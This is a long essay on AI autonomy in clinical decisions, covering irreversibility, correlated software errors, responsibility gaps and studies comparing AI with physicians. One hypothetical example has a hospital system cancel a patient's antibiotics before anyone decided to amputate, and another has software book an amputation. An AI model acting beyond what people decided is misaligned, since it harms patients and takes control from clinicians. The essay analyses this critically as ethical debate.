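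Waiting is worthwhile only if it brings information. If the test is useless, operating late (1.75) is worse than operating now (2.5). The same is true of review. A second surgeon may learn something by examining the foot, but probably not by rereading the same screen.

Irreversibility matters because it keeps the harm at 20 units. If surgeons could undo most of the damage and reduce the harm to 2 units, operating now would be worth 7 units and the patient should not wait. So a hospital has more reason to pause before an amputation than before a course of tablets, even when it is equally unsure of the diagnosis.

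The calculation is the same whether a doctor or an AI system decides. If anything, better software weakens the case for waiting, because in this example operating at once becomes the better choice when the probability of disease rises above about 95%. A system that correctly put the probability at 98% would be right to recommend surgery without the test. But if the system reported 98% when the true figure was 75%, the patient would get immediate surgery, worth 2.5, instead of testing first, worth 6.75. Hospitals therefore need to know whether a system's probabilities are accurate before they let it skip a test that precedes an irreversible procedure.

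Doctors already use the same reasoning when they monitor a disease with regular tests and treat it only if it progresses. *A Real Options Approach to Watchful Waiting* (Driffield and Smith, 2007) describes this practice as preserving the option to start treatment.

*The Option Value of Life* applies the idea to death, which it models as an irreversible disinvestment. It argues that staying alive can be in a person's interest even when it is not expected to make her life go better. Suppose a patient is on a ventilator after a head injury and her doctors cannot yet tell whether she will wake. Another week of treatment may make this much clearer, and they can still withdraw it afterwards. But that option can expire. If she starts breathing on her own but never wakes, removing the ventilator will no longer end her life, and she may survive for years in a condition she would have refused.

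### When delay does the damage

Sunstein warns that decision-makers often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Cutting carbon emissions requires spending that can't be recovered, while failing to cut them allows lasting damage to the climate. In emergency medicine, both treating and not treating a patient can have irreversible consequences, and there is much less time to decide.

In most strokes, a clot blocks an artery and part of the brain begins to die within minutes. A drug can dissolve the clot, but it can also cause a fatal haemorrhage. A brain scan is worth waiting for, because it quickly shows whether the patient is already bleeding. Waiting until the next morning for a specialist would usually be a mistake. In the numerical example, if the delay caused a loss of 8 units, waiting would be worth 1.5, less than operating immediately.

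Option value favours whichever choice is easier to undo. That usually means waiting, but when clinicians suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, it means treating. If the laboratory finds no infection, they can stop the antibiotic the next day, and most patients will have lost little by taking it, but a patient who has sepsis and goes without it overnight may be impossible to save.

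A rule that a person must approve every irreversible act could therefore cause irreversible harm if it ignored the consequences of not acting. If software may not start an antibiotic without a doctor's signature and the only doctor is operating, the rule delays the patient's treatment. The defibrillator is the extreme case, since nobody could approve its shock in time. In such cases, a hospital would do better to decide in advance which treatments may start without approval and have a person review them soon afterwards.

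The woman's choice lies between these cases. Antibiotics and an attempt to restore her blood supply keep amputation available for later, while amputation now rules out saving the leg. But keeping the choice open raises her risk of dying within a year, and death would end all her options. Her surgeons could reduce that risk by agreeing to examine the foot again after three days, when they may know whether blood is reaching it. The second hospital's system instead made waiting more dangerous by cancelling her antibiotics before anyone had decided to amputate.

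### One error across many patients

A mistake in software can recur wherever the software runs. Suppose 400 hospitals use one system to decide whether to amputate a leg, and each treats five such patients a week. A flaw makes the system wrongly choose amputation for one patient in 100, always one with an unusual pattern of blood flow. If nobody finds the flaw for 26 weeks, 520 people lose a leg they could have kept. A surgeon who made the same mistake and treated five such patients a week would wrongly amputate about one leg in that time.

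If 400 surgeons each erred in one case in 100, they would also wrongly amputate about 520 legs, so the total alone does not count against the system. But the surgeons' errors would have different causes. One might misread scans and another might operate too readily when tired, so a patient who got a second opinion would have a fair chance of avoiding the mistake. If hospitals shared the same software, a patient with the unusual blood flow could get the same wrong answer at a second hospital. Repeated errors may also fall on one group of patients, who would bear nearly all the harm from a system that worked well on average.

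Shared errors can also be harder to notice. Each hospital in the example would see about one wrong amputation in half a year, and its staff might put it down to bad luck. Only someone who compared cases from many hospitals would see the pattern, and if every hospital followed the system, they would have no differently treated patients to compare against.

In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine controlled by ordinary software rather than AI, gave massive overdoses to at least six patients in the United States and Canada. The same fault caused two of the overdoses at one Texas hospital within a month, because staff returned the machine to use after the first accident without finding the cause.

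People can also repeat an irreversible mistake on a large scale when a bad guideline or a fashionable theory misleads a whole profession. American surgeons performed tens of thousands of lobotomies, which cut connections in the front of the brain, before the operation fell out of favour. Some doctors refused to perform them, whereas copies of one program would normally all make the same decision.

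Once someone finds the error, one update can correct the software in all 400 hospitals, whereas teaching 400 surgeons a new habit may take years. If the flaw had caused missed statin doses, the hospitals could then resume the tablets with little lasting damage, but a correction could not reverse the amputations already performed on 520 patients.

This is a reason to introduce such a system gradually. If only four hospitals used it for the first 26 weeks, the flaw would lead to the loss of about five legs instead of 520, provided someone checked each case closely enough to notice it. Utah's phased prescription pilot follows similar logic, as does the practice of giving a new drug to the first volunteers one at a time. But if the system was better than the surgeons overall, some patients at the other 396 hospitals would lose a leg or die because of the delay.

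## Why someone must be able to answer for harm

Suppose one of the 520 people who lost a leg because of the flawed system wants to know who is responsible. Her hospital bought the system because it outperformed surgeons in trials. The developer tested it on thousands of patients, but none had her unusual pattern of blood flow. Her surgeon performed the amputation the system selected. If the hospital, developer and surgeon all acted reasonably and the system cannot answer to anyone, perhaps nobody is responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone should be responsible but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

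Under premise 3b, present software cannot answer for harm, because nobody can blame it, sanction it or make it repair the harm. If responsibility gaps are real, the people involved with it may be unable to answer for its decisions either.

### How a learning machine can leave nobody responsible

Philosophers usually set two conditions for responsibility. The person knew or should have known the relevant facts, and had enough control over the outcome. A nurse who injects a drug from a vial that the factory mislabelled fails the knowledge condition. If somebody knocks her arm during the injection, she fails the control condition.

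Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can leave no one with enough knowledge or control to be held responsible. An ordinary machine does what its manual describes, so by supplying the manual, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator. Someone who burns his house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it.

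A learning machine changes after it leaves the factory. Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but could not have predicted that wait. Such a system learns by trial and error, so some of its errors are part of learning rather than defects in its construction.

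Matthias's medical example is software that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in return. A false alarm is not immediately dangerous, but it can cause a healthy patient great distress and expense. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmers if everyone knew the software's limits beforehand, because they chose the less harmful kind of error. A pathologist could check each result, but a clinic that had one would not need the software. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody is responsible because nobody had enough control.

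The lung cancer case is weaker than the lift case. The designers knew that there would be false alarms, so a patient can ask them why they accepted so many. They could not know which patients would get one, but a surgeon who knows that two in 100 of her patients will develop an infection cannot know which ones either, and she still has to answer for her infection control. Matthias replies that a statistic about a machine's performance is no guarantee against error and so does not settle who is responsible. But by that standard, hardly any surgeon would be responsible for a complication. His argument works best for kinds of error that nobody had reason to expect, such as the one involving unusual blood flow.

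Many clinical systems stop learning before they reach patients and change only when the developer releases an update. This avoids the lift's problem, but developers still cannot read what a neural network has learned. They can only test it on examples, so they may not discover what it failed to learn until a patient is harmed.

### Programmers, commanders and machines

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) considered a weapon that chooses its own targets and deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He argued that neither the programmers, the commanding officer nor the machine could be responsible.

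Blaming the programmers may be unfair if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong target. If the weapon also learns from experience, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The officer accepts a risk when he sends the weapon out, as he does when he orders artillery fire that may land off target. But the more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame him for the choice. Sparrow argues that the machine can't be punished either, because punishment has to make the offender suffer and a victim's relatives would not accept a robot's "suffering" as real.

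Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who have too much autonomy for their commanders to control them fully but too little understanding to deserve punishment. He thinks using such a weapon is unfair either to the person unjustly killed, because nobody answers for the death, or to the officer, who is punished for something he did not control. He also thinks the least an army owes its enemies is for someone to accept responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who that person is and why they were killed.

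In a hospital, the developer corresponds to the programmers, and the manager who installed the system corresponds to the officer. The comparison is imperfect because patients can agree to the risk that a system will go wrong, while enemy soldiers have no say. Medicine also accepts some deaths for which nobody is to blame, such as a fatal reaction to an anaesthetic in a patient with no known allergy. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war too, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. A critic of autonomous clinical AI would have to show that typically nobody can be held responsible for its errors.

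Sparrow's reason for ruling out the machine depends on premise 1, as Véliz's does. He also ties responsibility closely to blame and punishment. An anaesthetist whose patient dies of an unforeseeable reaction deserves neither blame nor punishment, but she would still wrong the family if she refused to talk to them.

### One overdose and three kinds of responsibility

The philosopher David Shoemaker distinguishes three kinds of responsibility in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). An act is attributable to someone when it reflects her character or values, so others can think better or worse of her for it. She is answerable when she owes others an explanation of what she did and why. She is accountable when others may blame her, punish her or require her to make amends because she has broken the norms of a role or relationship.

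Suppose a man with a clot in his lung receives too much heparin, a blood thinner, and a bleed in his brain leaves him unable to speak. If his doctor noticed that the weight on his chart looked wrong but ignored it because she wanted to go home, she bears all three kinds of responsibility. The overdose reflects how little she cared about his safety, she owes him an explanation, and a medical board can discipline her.

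Perhaps a conscientious nurse instead misread 1,000 units as 10,000. She breached a norm of her role, so she is accountable, and the hospital may require her to retrain. She also owes the man an explanation. But the slip barely reflects her values, so it is not attributable to her in Shoemaker's sense.

Or the laboratory may have swapped two blood samples, and the doctor ordered a dose that was right for the result she received. She broke no rule, so nobody should sanction her. She is still answerable, because she has to go to the patient's bedside and explain what happened.

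Finally, a visitor at the next bed may have seen the drip running far too fast and said nothing because the man's snoring had annoyed her. Her silence is attributable to her and reflects badly on her, but she has no role on the ward, so no professional body can discipline her.

If software set the dose, none of the three kinds of responsibility applies to it. It has no values of its own to judge, a fine would cost it nothing, and although it can generate an explanation, it has no duty to give one. The people who built, bought or used the software may still be responsible for the overdose in one or more of these ways.

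Philosophers dispute these distinctions. Angela Smith's (2012) reply, also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, defends a unified account of responsibility. Even if she is right about the concept, the distinctions are useful in a hospital, because a family that wants an explanation needs something different from a board deciding whether to suspend a licence.

### The lorry driver

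The doctor who received the wrong blood result is in a similar position to a lorry driver described by the philosopher Bernard Williams. The driver runs over a child in an accident he could not have foreseen or prevented, but it still seems right that he should apologize to the family and explain what happened. This is puzzling, because people normally owe apologies and explanations only for things they are responsible for.

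In *Strict Moral Answerability*, Maximilian Kiener argues that the driver is responsible in one sense, even though he is not at fault. Kiener holds that a person is answerable for a harm if he caused it and had an obligation to guard against it. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase standing behind it has caused the damage, but people have no duty to guard against vases behind doors, so Kiener thinks he owes no explanation. Drivers do have a duty to guard against hitting people, so on Kiener's account the driver owes one.

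Many people would apologize for the vase anyway, so the distinction may be less sharp than Kiener suggests. This objection matters less in medicine, because clinicians clearly have a duty to guard against harming their patients. Kiener's account makes responsibility gaps harder to find, because the driver is answerable even though he meets neither the knowledge nor the control condition.

### Doctors who rely on AI

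Alberto Giubilini, an Oxford ethicist, applies these ideas to medicine. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, takes the case of a doctor who relies on software that misses an early skin cancer. She has a professional duty to prevent harm to her patients, and her decision to rely on the software helped to cause the harm. On Kiener's account she is answerable, even if she could not have known that the software was wrong. (Giubilini himself says that the lorry driver is not morally responsible, but he uses that phrase for blame. He agrees with Kiener about what the driver owes the family.)

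The doctor may have a good explanation for using the software. If it was more accurate than she was, using it was in the patient's interest. The Bolam test in English law might also clear her of negligence if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical professionals accepts. She would still have been answerable, because she had to explain her decision.

It may be fair to expect a doctor to answer for an AI's result even when she can't trace its origin. The philosopher Daniel Tigard, whom Giubilini cites, argues that human judgement is often opaque too. A doctor may dismiss a patient's symptoms because of a bias she doesn't know she has, and others still hold her responsible for the missed diagnosis.

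Benjamin Lang and colleagues, whom Giubilini also discusses, object that even software more accurate than the doctor may not be accurate enough, and that the patient may have been entitled to a second test or a longer examination. They do think there is a gap in responsibility, and propose that clinicians, developers and others share answerability for it. A patient might reasonably worry that each would refer her to the others.

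Giubilini concludes that whether AI leaves a gap in responsibility depends on what doctors owed their patients before AI. If they owe reasonable care and an explanation when something goes wrong, AI leaves no gap. If they owe each patient some minimum chance of a correct diagnosis, opaque software might leave one, although the duty to close it could fall on the health system instead of the doctor.

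### When no person approved the decision

Giubilini limits his analysis to cases in which a person decides whether to act on the AI's output. He thinks his points plausibly apply to a health system that lets AI make the final decision, but says this needs further analysis.

Kiener's two conditions extend to such cases fairly easily. The hospital where software selected the amputation had a duty to protect the woman with the infected foot from harm, and it helped cause the loss of her leg by letting the system book the operation. If the amputation was a mistake, the hospital is therefore answerable for it. The surgeon is answerable too, even though he did not choose the operation, because he had the same duty and cut off the leg himself.

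The explanations they could give are a bigger problem. A surgeon who accepts a system's recommendation can say why he accepted it for this patient. He examined her foot, heard about the two flights of stairs and still thought the infection too dangerous. If nobody made that judgement, the hospital can only explain why it trusts the system, perhaps by citing the system's death rates. This justifies the hospital's policy but does not explain why this woman lost her leg. Any reasons the system generated for her case might not be what led to its choice.

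For some decisions, an explanation of the policy is enough. A patient whose insulin pump gave the wrong dose will probably want to know that the sensor failed and whether it could happen again. A woman whose leg was amputated may also want to know that someone considered what her life would be like without it. A defender of autonomous AI can reply that some surgeons explain themselves badly, and that a patient who validly handed the decision to software accepted a less personal answer. That reply has some force, but not for a patient who signed only the hospital's general admission form.

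Someone could agree in advance to answer for the system. Kiener (2025) develops the idea that taking responsibility is a moral power, like consent. If a hospital director used this power, patients would know whom to approach after a mistake, but she could explain the individual decision no better than the hospital could.

### Semler's morally competent machine

Even if engineers one day build an AI system that is morally responsible for its decisions, Semler thinks it could still be the wrong decision-maker. *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)* (2025) outlines her view, and a chapter of her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), gives the full argument.

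Semler rejects the conclusion that people should be indifferent between a human doctor and an equally competent machine, because some roles require more than moral competence. The machine she imagines feels nothing, as in her defence of moral agency without consciousness. The argument for indifference starts from two human doctors who are equally good at medicine and at moral reasoning. There seems to be no reason to prefer either of them, so preferring a human to an equally competent machine looks like prejudice in favour of one's own species.

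One of Semler's examples is a mechanic deciding whether to move a customer up the queue because the customer's cat is ill. A machine could make this decision if it considered the customer's claim properly. Another example is a military commander deciding whether to send a soldier on a mission that may kill her. Semler thinks a human should make that decision.

She traces the difference to two asymmetries. First, she assumes that only conscious beings can be wronged, so the machine could wrong people but they could not wrong it. Second, the machine could understand guilt and grief without feeling them. A soldier and a machine therefore could not have the mutual relationship that soldiers and commanders need. The machine could admit a mistake and change its behaviour, but people who have suffered a serious wrong often also want the wrongdoer to feel bad.

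Semler applies this to doctors cautiously. For screening and one-off appointments, she thinks it plausible that patients should be indifferent between a human and an equally competent machine. In long-term treatment, they may have reason to want a doctor who feels the gravity of their situation, even if this doesn't change the medical advice. They may also want someone they can resent if the treatment fails. She allows that the answer may sometimes depend on what the patient values, and she doesn't claim that patients have a right to a human decision.

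Her argument assumes that the human and the machine are equally competent. It gives patients a reason to prefer the human when the two are otherwise equal, but no way to decide how much extra risk of death that preference is worth. If a machine saved seven more of every 100 patients, someone would still have to weigh those lives against the value of a doctor who could feel remorse.

The point about relationships also supports having a human doctor more clearly than giving that doctor the final decision. Even if software chose the treatment, the woman could have a surgeon who knew her well and visited her every day. Semler could reply that patients trust doctors partly because doctors take decisions about them seriously, and that a surgeon with no say could offer only sympathy. This seems right for a choice as personal as amputation, but less so for a routine change of dose.

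Semler is stricter about current AI systems, which she does not consider moral agents. In another chapter of the thesis, she argues that letting them make moral decisions replaces actions with mere behaviour, even when the results are accurate. If an AI system unjustly takes someone's job or leg, the decision itself is no longer a wrong that anyone did to that person, although people may have done wrong earlier by delegating it. She concludes that people should keep making high-stakes and difficult moral decisions, but allows that those affected may waive this protection, for instance if they care only about compensation.

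### Organizations that answer for their machines

Hospitals and companies feel nothing, but courts can order them to pay damages and regulators can shut them down. Semler discusses an argument by Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess that a company can even have a working equivalent of guilt. It can accept that it did wrong, compensate the victims and change the practices that led to the harm. If Björnsson and Hess are right, an entity can be accountable without being sentient, so the answerability argument does not require premise 1.

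Companies can be held accountable partly through the people in them. An AI system contains no such people, so it does not follow that it is accountable too. A fine affects a company because it has money and the people who run it want to keep it. After an oil spill, an executive can also take responsibility in public and feel ashamed. Semler thinks this matters because people want someone to feel the weight of what happened, which the company as a whole cannot do.

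The example of companies raises a different problem for the numbered argument. Premise 2 requires whoever makes the final decision to be able to answer for the result, but a hospital can answer for a machine that can't answer for itself. If an insulin pump gives a harmful dose, the patient can demand an explanation and payment from its manufacturer, and few people think the pump should have to answer. A defender of premise 2 needs to explain why amputation is different. The best reason is that the hospital can compensate the patient for the decision but can't say why it was right for this woman.

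Insurance can provide money even when nobody was at fault, and Matthias noted that societies use insurance and taxes to spread the cost of such accidents. This helps, because someone who has lost a leg may need a prosthesis more urgently than she needs to know who was at fault. But a payment does not explain what happened or ensure that anyone corrects the software before it is used on the next patient. If people are owed an explanation as well as money, insurance alone does not close the responsibility gap.

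### When a responsibility gap is welcome

In *Tragic choices and the virtue of techno-responsibility gaps* (2022), John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, argues that some responsibility gaps may be a good thing. He considers choices between moral demands that cannot all be met, where every option leaves some wrong behind. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it may make a defensible choice and still feel guilty for years. If software made the choice, she would not have to bear that guilt.

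Danaher's alternative, which he calls responsibilisation, is for people to face such choices and accept responsibility for them. This is more honest, but harder on the doctor. His argument shows that a responsibility gap can have benefits as well as drawbacks, and that anyone who insists on human responsibility should count the harm it does to the people who bear it.

If software decides who gets a ventilator, nobody has to feel guilty about the choice, but that mostly benefits the person who would otherwise have made it. It doesn't help the patient who goes without, and his family may feel worse if nobody can tell them who decided. The hospital also keeps some responsibility, because someone has to decide whether the software should favour the younger patient or the one who arrived first, and that person can be asked to justify the rule.

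Semler accepts that delegation might be better in these rare cases, but thinks making hard moral decisions generally helps people develop as moral agents. Danaher's argument fits the amputation poorly, because the surgeon does not have to choose between two people's lives. The woman can make the choice herself, or ask someone else to make it if she finds it too painful.

### Blame without control

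The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the nearest human operator can protect the technology and the company behind it.

This is close to the injustice that Sparrow feared for the commanding officer, and it could happen in medicine too. Omeljančiuk and colleagues write that clinicians are increasingly held responsible for the outputs of algorithms whose workings they can't see. A hospital could satisfy premise 3b on paper by naming a physician as responsible for every decision its software made, even if she had no time to examine the patients and no power to stop the treatment.

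Elish objects to blaming the wrong person, which leaves open whether someone with real control should answer for the harm. The surgeon who carried out the amputation the software chose may owe the woman an explanation, as the lorry driver owes one to the child's family. But if a medical board took away his licence for a choice he did not make and had no chance to question, it would, in Shoemaker's terms, be treating someone who was only answerable as if he were accountable. He would deserve blame if he saw that the foot could be saved and operated anyway.

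The later phases of Doctronic's pilot in Utah would create a different problem. The state's agreement partly shields the named physician from discipline for renewals she never reviewed, which is fair to her. But if a bad renewal harmed a patient, the doctor named on the bottle might be unable to explain why the patient had been given the tablets.

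## Whether AI alone gives better care than physicians using AI

With a physician in charge, a person can explain and answer for each decision. But if the physician's changes make the software's decisions worse, some patients will die or lose limbs. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla expect physicians to worsen the decisions in many medical tasks. In their August 2026 JAMA essay, they argue that AI alone is likely to give better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI.

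Medical informatics has long assumed that a person and a computer together will outperform either alone. This is the field's "fundamental theorem", according to *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026). The physician Robert Wachter similarly predicts that AI-aided physicians will provide the best care and that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and his co-authors quote Wachter's prediction but reject it.

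### The case for leaving physicians out

In the essay's opening, which Khosla Ventures has republished, the authors think AI already matches or beats licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from a patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They accept that surgery, childbirth and colonoscopy still need a clinician's hands.

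They argue that AI is becoming consistently better than physicians at these tasks, and that once it is, physicians who can change its answers will tend to make them worse. They predict that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes studies comparing AI systems with physicians. In 159 simulated consultations, assessors rated history-taking favourably in 85% of cases for AMIE, a Google system, and 50% for physicians. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. A Microsoft system solved 56 difficult cases about four times as often as physicians did, and its tests cost 19.1% less.

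These comparisons put the physicians at a disadvantage. In the Microsoft study, they could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, as they normally would for a difficult case. In the AMIE study, they had to interview actors by text chat. The results are good evidence that the software can reason about a case, but they probably overstate how much better it would do than a physician in a clinic.

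For the second step, the authors rely on research about how people combine their judgement with a machine's. They point to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from software even after learning that the software is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject have found this aversion, which is strongest among highly trained experts. The authors also expect physicians who rely on AI to lose some of the skill they would need to correct it.

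The authors compare medicine with chess. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and for some years afterwards a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone. By 2017, computers playing alone had overtaken even the best teams of players and computers.

*Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) treats radiology as an exception, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. It also includes the caveats that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, that physicians matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, and that language models still behave unpredictably under adversarial testing.

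Some of the authors could profit from the change they predict. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and in OpenAI, whose models produced several of the results the essay cites. A hostile opinion piece, The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm that invests in healthcare. The American Medical Association also has an interest, since it represents physicians, whose work is in question.

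None of this makes the studies wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at which studies the authors left out. They dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. That is a fair reason, but some of the evidence they rely on is just as old, including a study of GPT-4 and a meta-analysis of experiments published before July 2023.

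### What the o1 study measured

The best-known recent comparison is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, Science, 2026). The researchers gave OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced physicians the written records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. They asked for a list of possible diagnoses at three points: when the patient arrived, after an emergency physician had seen them, and when they were admitted. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told whether o1 or a physician had written each one, and they could rarely tell.

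When patients arrived, the model gave the correct diagnosis or something very close to it in 67.1% of the 76 cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. It did so for nine more patients than the better physician. By admission, when more information was available, the difference had shrunk to two patients (81.6% against 78.9%) and was no longer statistically significant.

The model only gave second opinions on these patients, based on records that nurses and doctors had already written, so even the "AI alone" result depended on people who had examined the patient and chosen what to write down. The model could not see that a patient looked grey or hear that they were short of breath. The two physicians it was compared with worked from the same text, so they lacked the advantage they would have had at the bedside.

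Diagnosis is also only part of emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency department decisions are often about who needs attention first, who can go home and what to do immediately. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, made a similar objection in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, criticizing a press release for describing the task as making emergency room decisions. Brodeur told eWeek, in *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, that a model might get the diagnosis right but suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient.

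In another part of the study, on treatment, the researchers gave o1-preview, an early version of the model, five written cases with questions about what to do next. Its median score was 89%. Physicians in an earlier study had scored 34% on the same cases with ordinary resources and 41% with help from GPT-4. This lead is much larger than the one in diagnosis, but it comes from five cases and a marking scheme that experts had written in advance.

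Liévin and colleagues at Google have since tested a system on treatment over several visits, using 100 scenarios with actors as patients. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in Nature Medicine, summarizes the study. Assessors judged the plan for the first visit appropriate in 95% of the system's cases and 72% of the primary care physicians'. The physicians again had to use an unfamiliar text chat.

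OpenAI has replaced o1, and the models in the other studies are older still. Newer models probably reason at least as well, so these scores probably aren't the limit of what AI can do. But the objections about written cases and actors would apply just as much even if a newer model scored perfectly.

### Physicians and AI working together

Even if AI outperforms physicians, involving a physician may not make care worse, so the second step of the essay's argument requires studies that test people alone, AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. According to Emanuel and his co-authors, at least 20 were in medicine.

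Vaccaro and colleagues compared each human-AI team with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. They measured the difference in standard deviations, where 0.5 counts as medium-sized. On average, the teams did slightly worse than the better of the two (−0.23). Teams did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

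Two of the experiments show how this can happen. Both used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. In the other, people had to identify birds. They were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI has made a mistake.

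Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or how confident it was, made no significant difference on average, which suggests that better displays may not fix the problem for hospitals. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's advice and then made the whole decision. Only three experiments divided the task in advance and gave the person and the AI the parts each did better. Those teams did better on average than either alone (+0.22), though there were too few results to rule out chance.

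The meta-analysis also found that people working with AI usually did better than people working without it (+0.64), so it supports giving physicians AI more clearly than removing physicians. Many participants were students or online workers, and nearly all the experiments predate the use of language models in clinics. How people respond to advice may change more slowly than the software, but physicians who have used a system for years might judge its errors better than someone who started using it an hour ago.

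Two randomized trials with GPT-4 tested the same question on physicians. Both are now mainly of historical interest as measures of AI. In the first, by Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 physicians were scored on their diagnostic reasoning in written cases. They scored 74% with ordinary resources and only 76% with GPT-4, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The second trial concerned treatment and gave a different result. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) randomly assigned 92 physicians to work with or without the model. Physicians alone scored 35.7%, physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so physicians using the model did almost as well as the model alone. o1-preview later scored far higher on the same five cases, but no physicians worked with it, so that result doesn't show whether they would have lowered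 its score.

Reviews of clinical research do not settle the question either. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 studies and found that AI can help clinicians, but that teams rarely combine the full strengths of both. Clinicians benefited more when they looked at the case and the AI's output at the same time. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone, and called the evidence highly uncertain.

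Other studies have found benefits from combining clinicians with AI. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* describes a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which input from physicians improved language models' diagnoses of complex cases. In another study, summarized in UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, one clinician and one language model were more accurate together than either was separately. A team can outperform its stronger member if the two make different mistakes and there is some way to pick out the right answer. The evidence therefore better supports Emanuel and his co-authors' claim that human review often fails to help than their suggestion that it will generally do harm.

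### How a human check can lower accuracy

Even a careful clinician can make an AI system's decisions less accurate overall by reviewing them. Suppose the system decides 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. A clinician reviews them all and corrects 40 of the 100 errors, but changes 54 correct answers to wrong ones. The number of correct decisions falls to 886.

900 + 40 − 54 = 886

The patients would have had 14 more correct decisions without the physician. She corrected 40 of the AI's 100 mistakes but wrongly overrode 54 of its 900 correct answers. Although she left 94% of the correct answers alone, they were nine times as common as the mistakes, so even a low rate of wrong overrides outweighed her corrections. She would improve the results only by making fewer than 40 wrong overrides, or about 4.4% of the correct answers.

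The calculation works for any system. If a is the share of cases the AI gets right, c the share of its errors that the clinician corrects, and w the share of its correct answers that she wrongly changes, then:

accuracy after review = a + (1 − a)c − aw

Review helps only if the clinician corrects more errors than she introduces, which means (1 − a)c must be greater than aw. As the AI improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to override by mistake. If the AI got 990 of the 1,000 cases right and she still corrected 40% of its errors, she would fix only four cases, so five wrong overrides would leave fewer cases right than if she had not reviewed them. If she still overrode 6% of its correct answers, about 935 cases would end up right instead of 990. Emanuel made this point in Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), using the example of a system that is right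 99.9% of the time.

The clinician's habits may change, however. If she learns that the system is nearly always right, she will probably overrule it less often, which lowers w. But c may fall too, because someone with automation bias accepts the machine's errors along with its correct answers. In the extreme case, she approves everything and her review has no effect on care, though the hospital still pays for it.

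Hospitals can also require a second clinician to agree before an override takes effect. Suppose the second clinician agrees with 36 of the 40 good overrides and 18 of the 54 bad ones. Then 918 cases end up right, more than with the AI alone. These numbers are invented, but Utah's renewal pilot already does something similar, with a second physician reviewing the renewals that the first one questions.

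### When the caught errors are the serious ones

Counting correct answers treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose that each of the 40 errors the clinician catches would have done 10 units of harm, such as an unnecessary amputation, and every other error does 1 unit, such as an extra blood test. Without her, the AI's 100 errors do 40 × 10 + 60 × 1 = 460 units of harm. With her, the 60 errors she misses and the 54 she adds do 114 units, about a quarter as much harm, even though there are 14 more errors.

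She prevents 40 errors and adds 54, so the errors she prevents need only be, on average, more than 1.35 times as harmful as those she adds for her to reduce total harm. But if she corrects trivial slips and dismisses a few correct warnings of sepsis, the fall from 900 to 886 understates the harm her review does.

Catching the worst errors is therefore at least as important as catching many errors, but most of the studies do not report whether clinicians caught the worst ones. Brodeur and colleagues did look at diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. At the first assessment, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly more than GPT-4, experienced physicians or trainees listed. The model's overall lead may therefore not extend to the cases where a mistake would matter most, though this comparison included only 18 cases.

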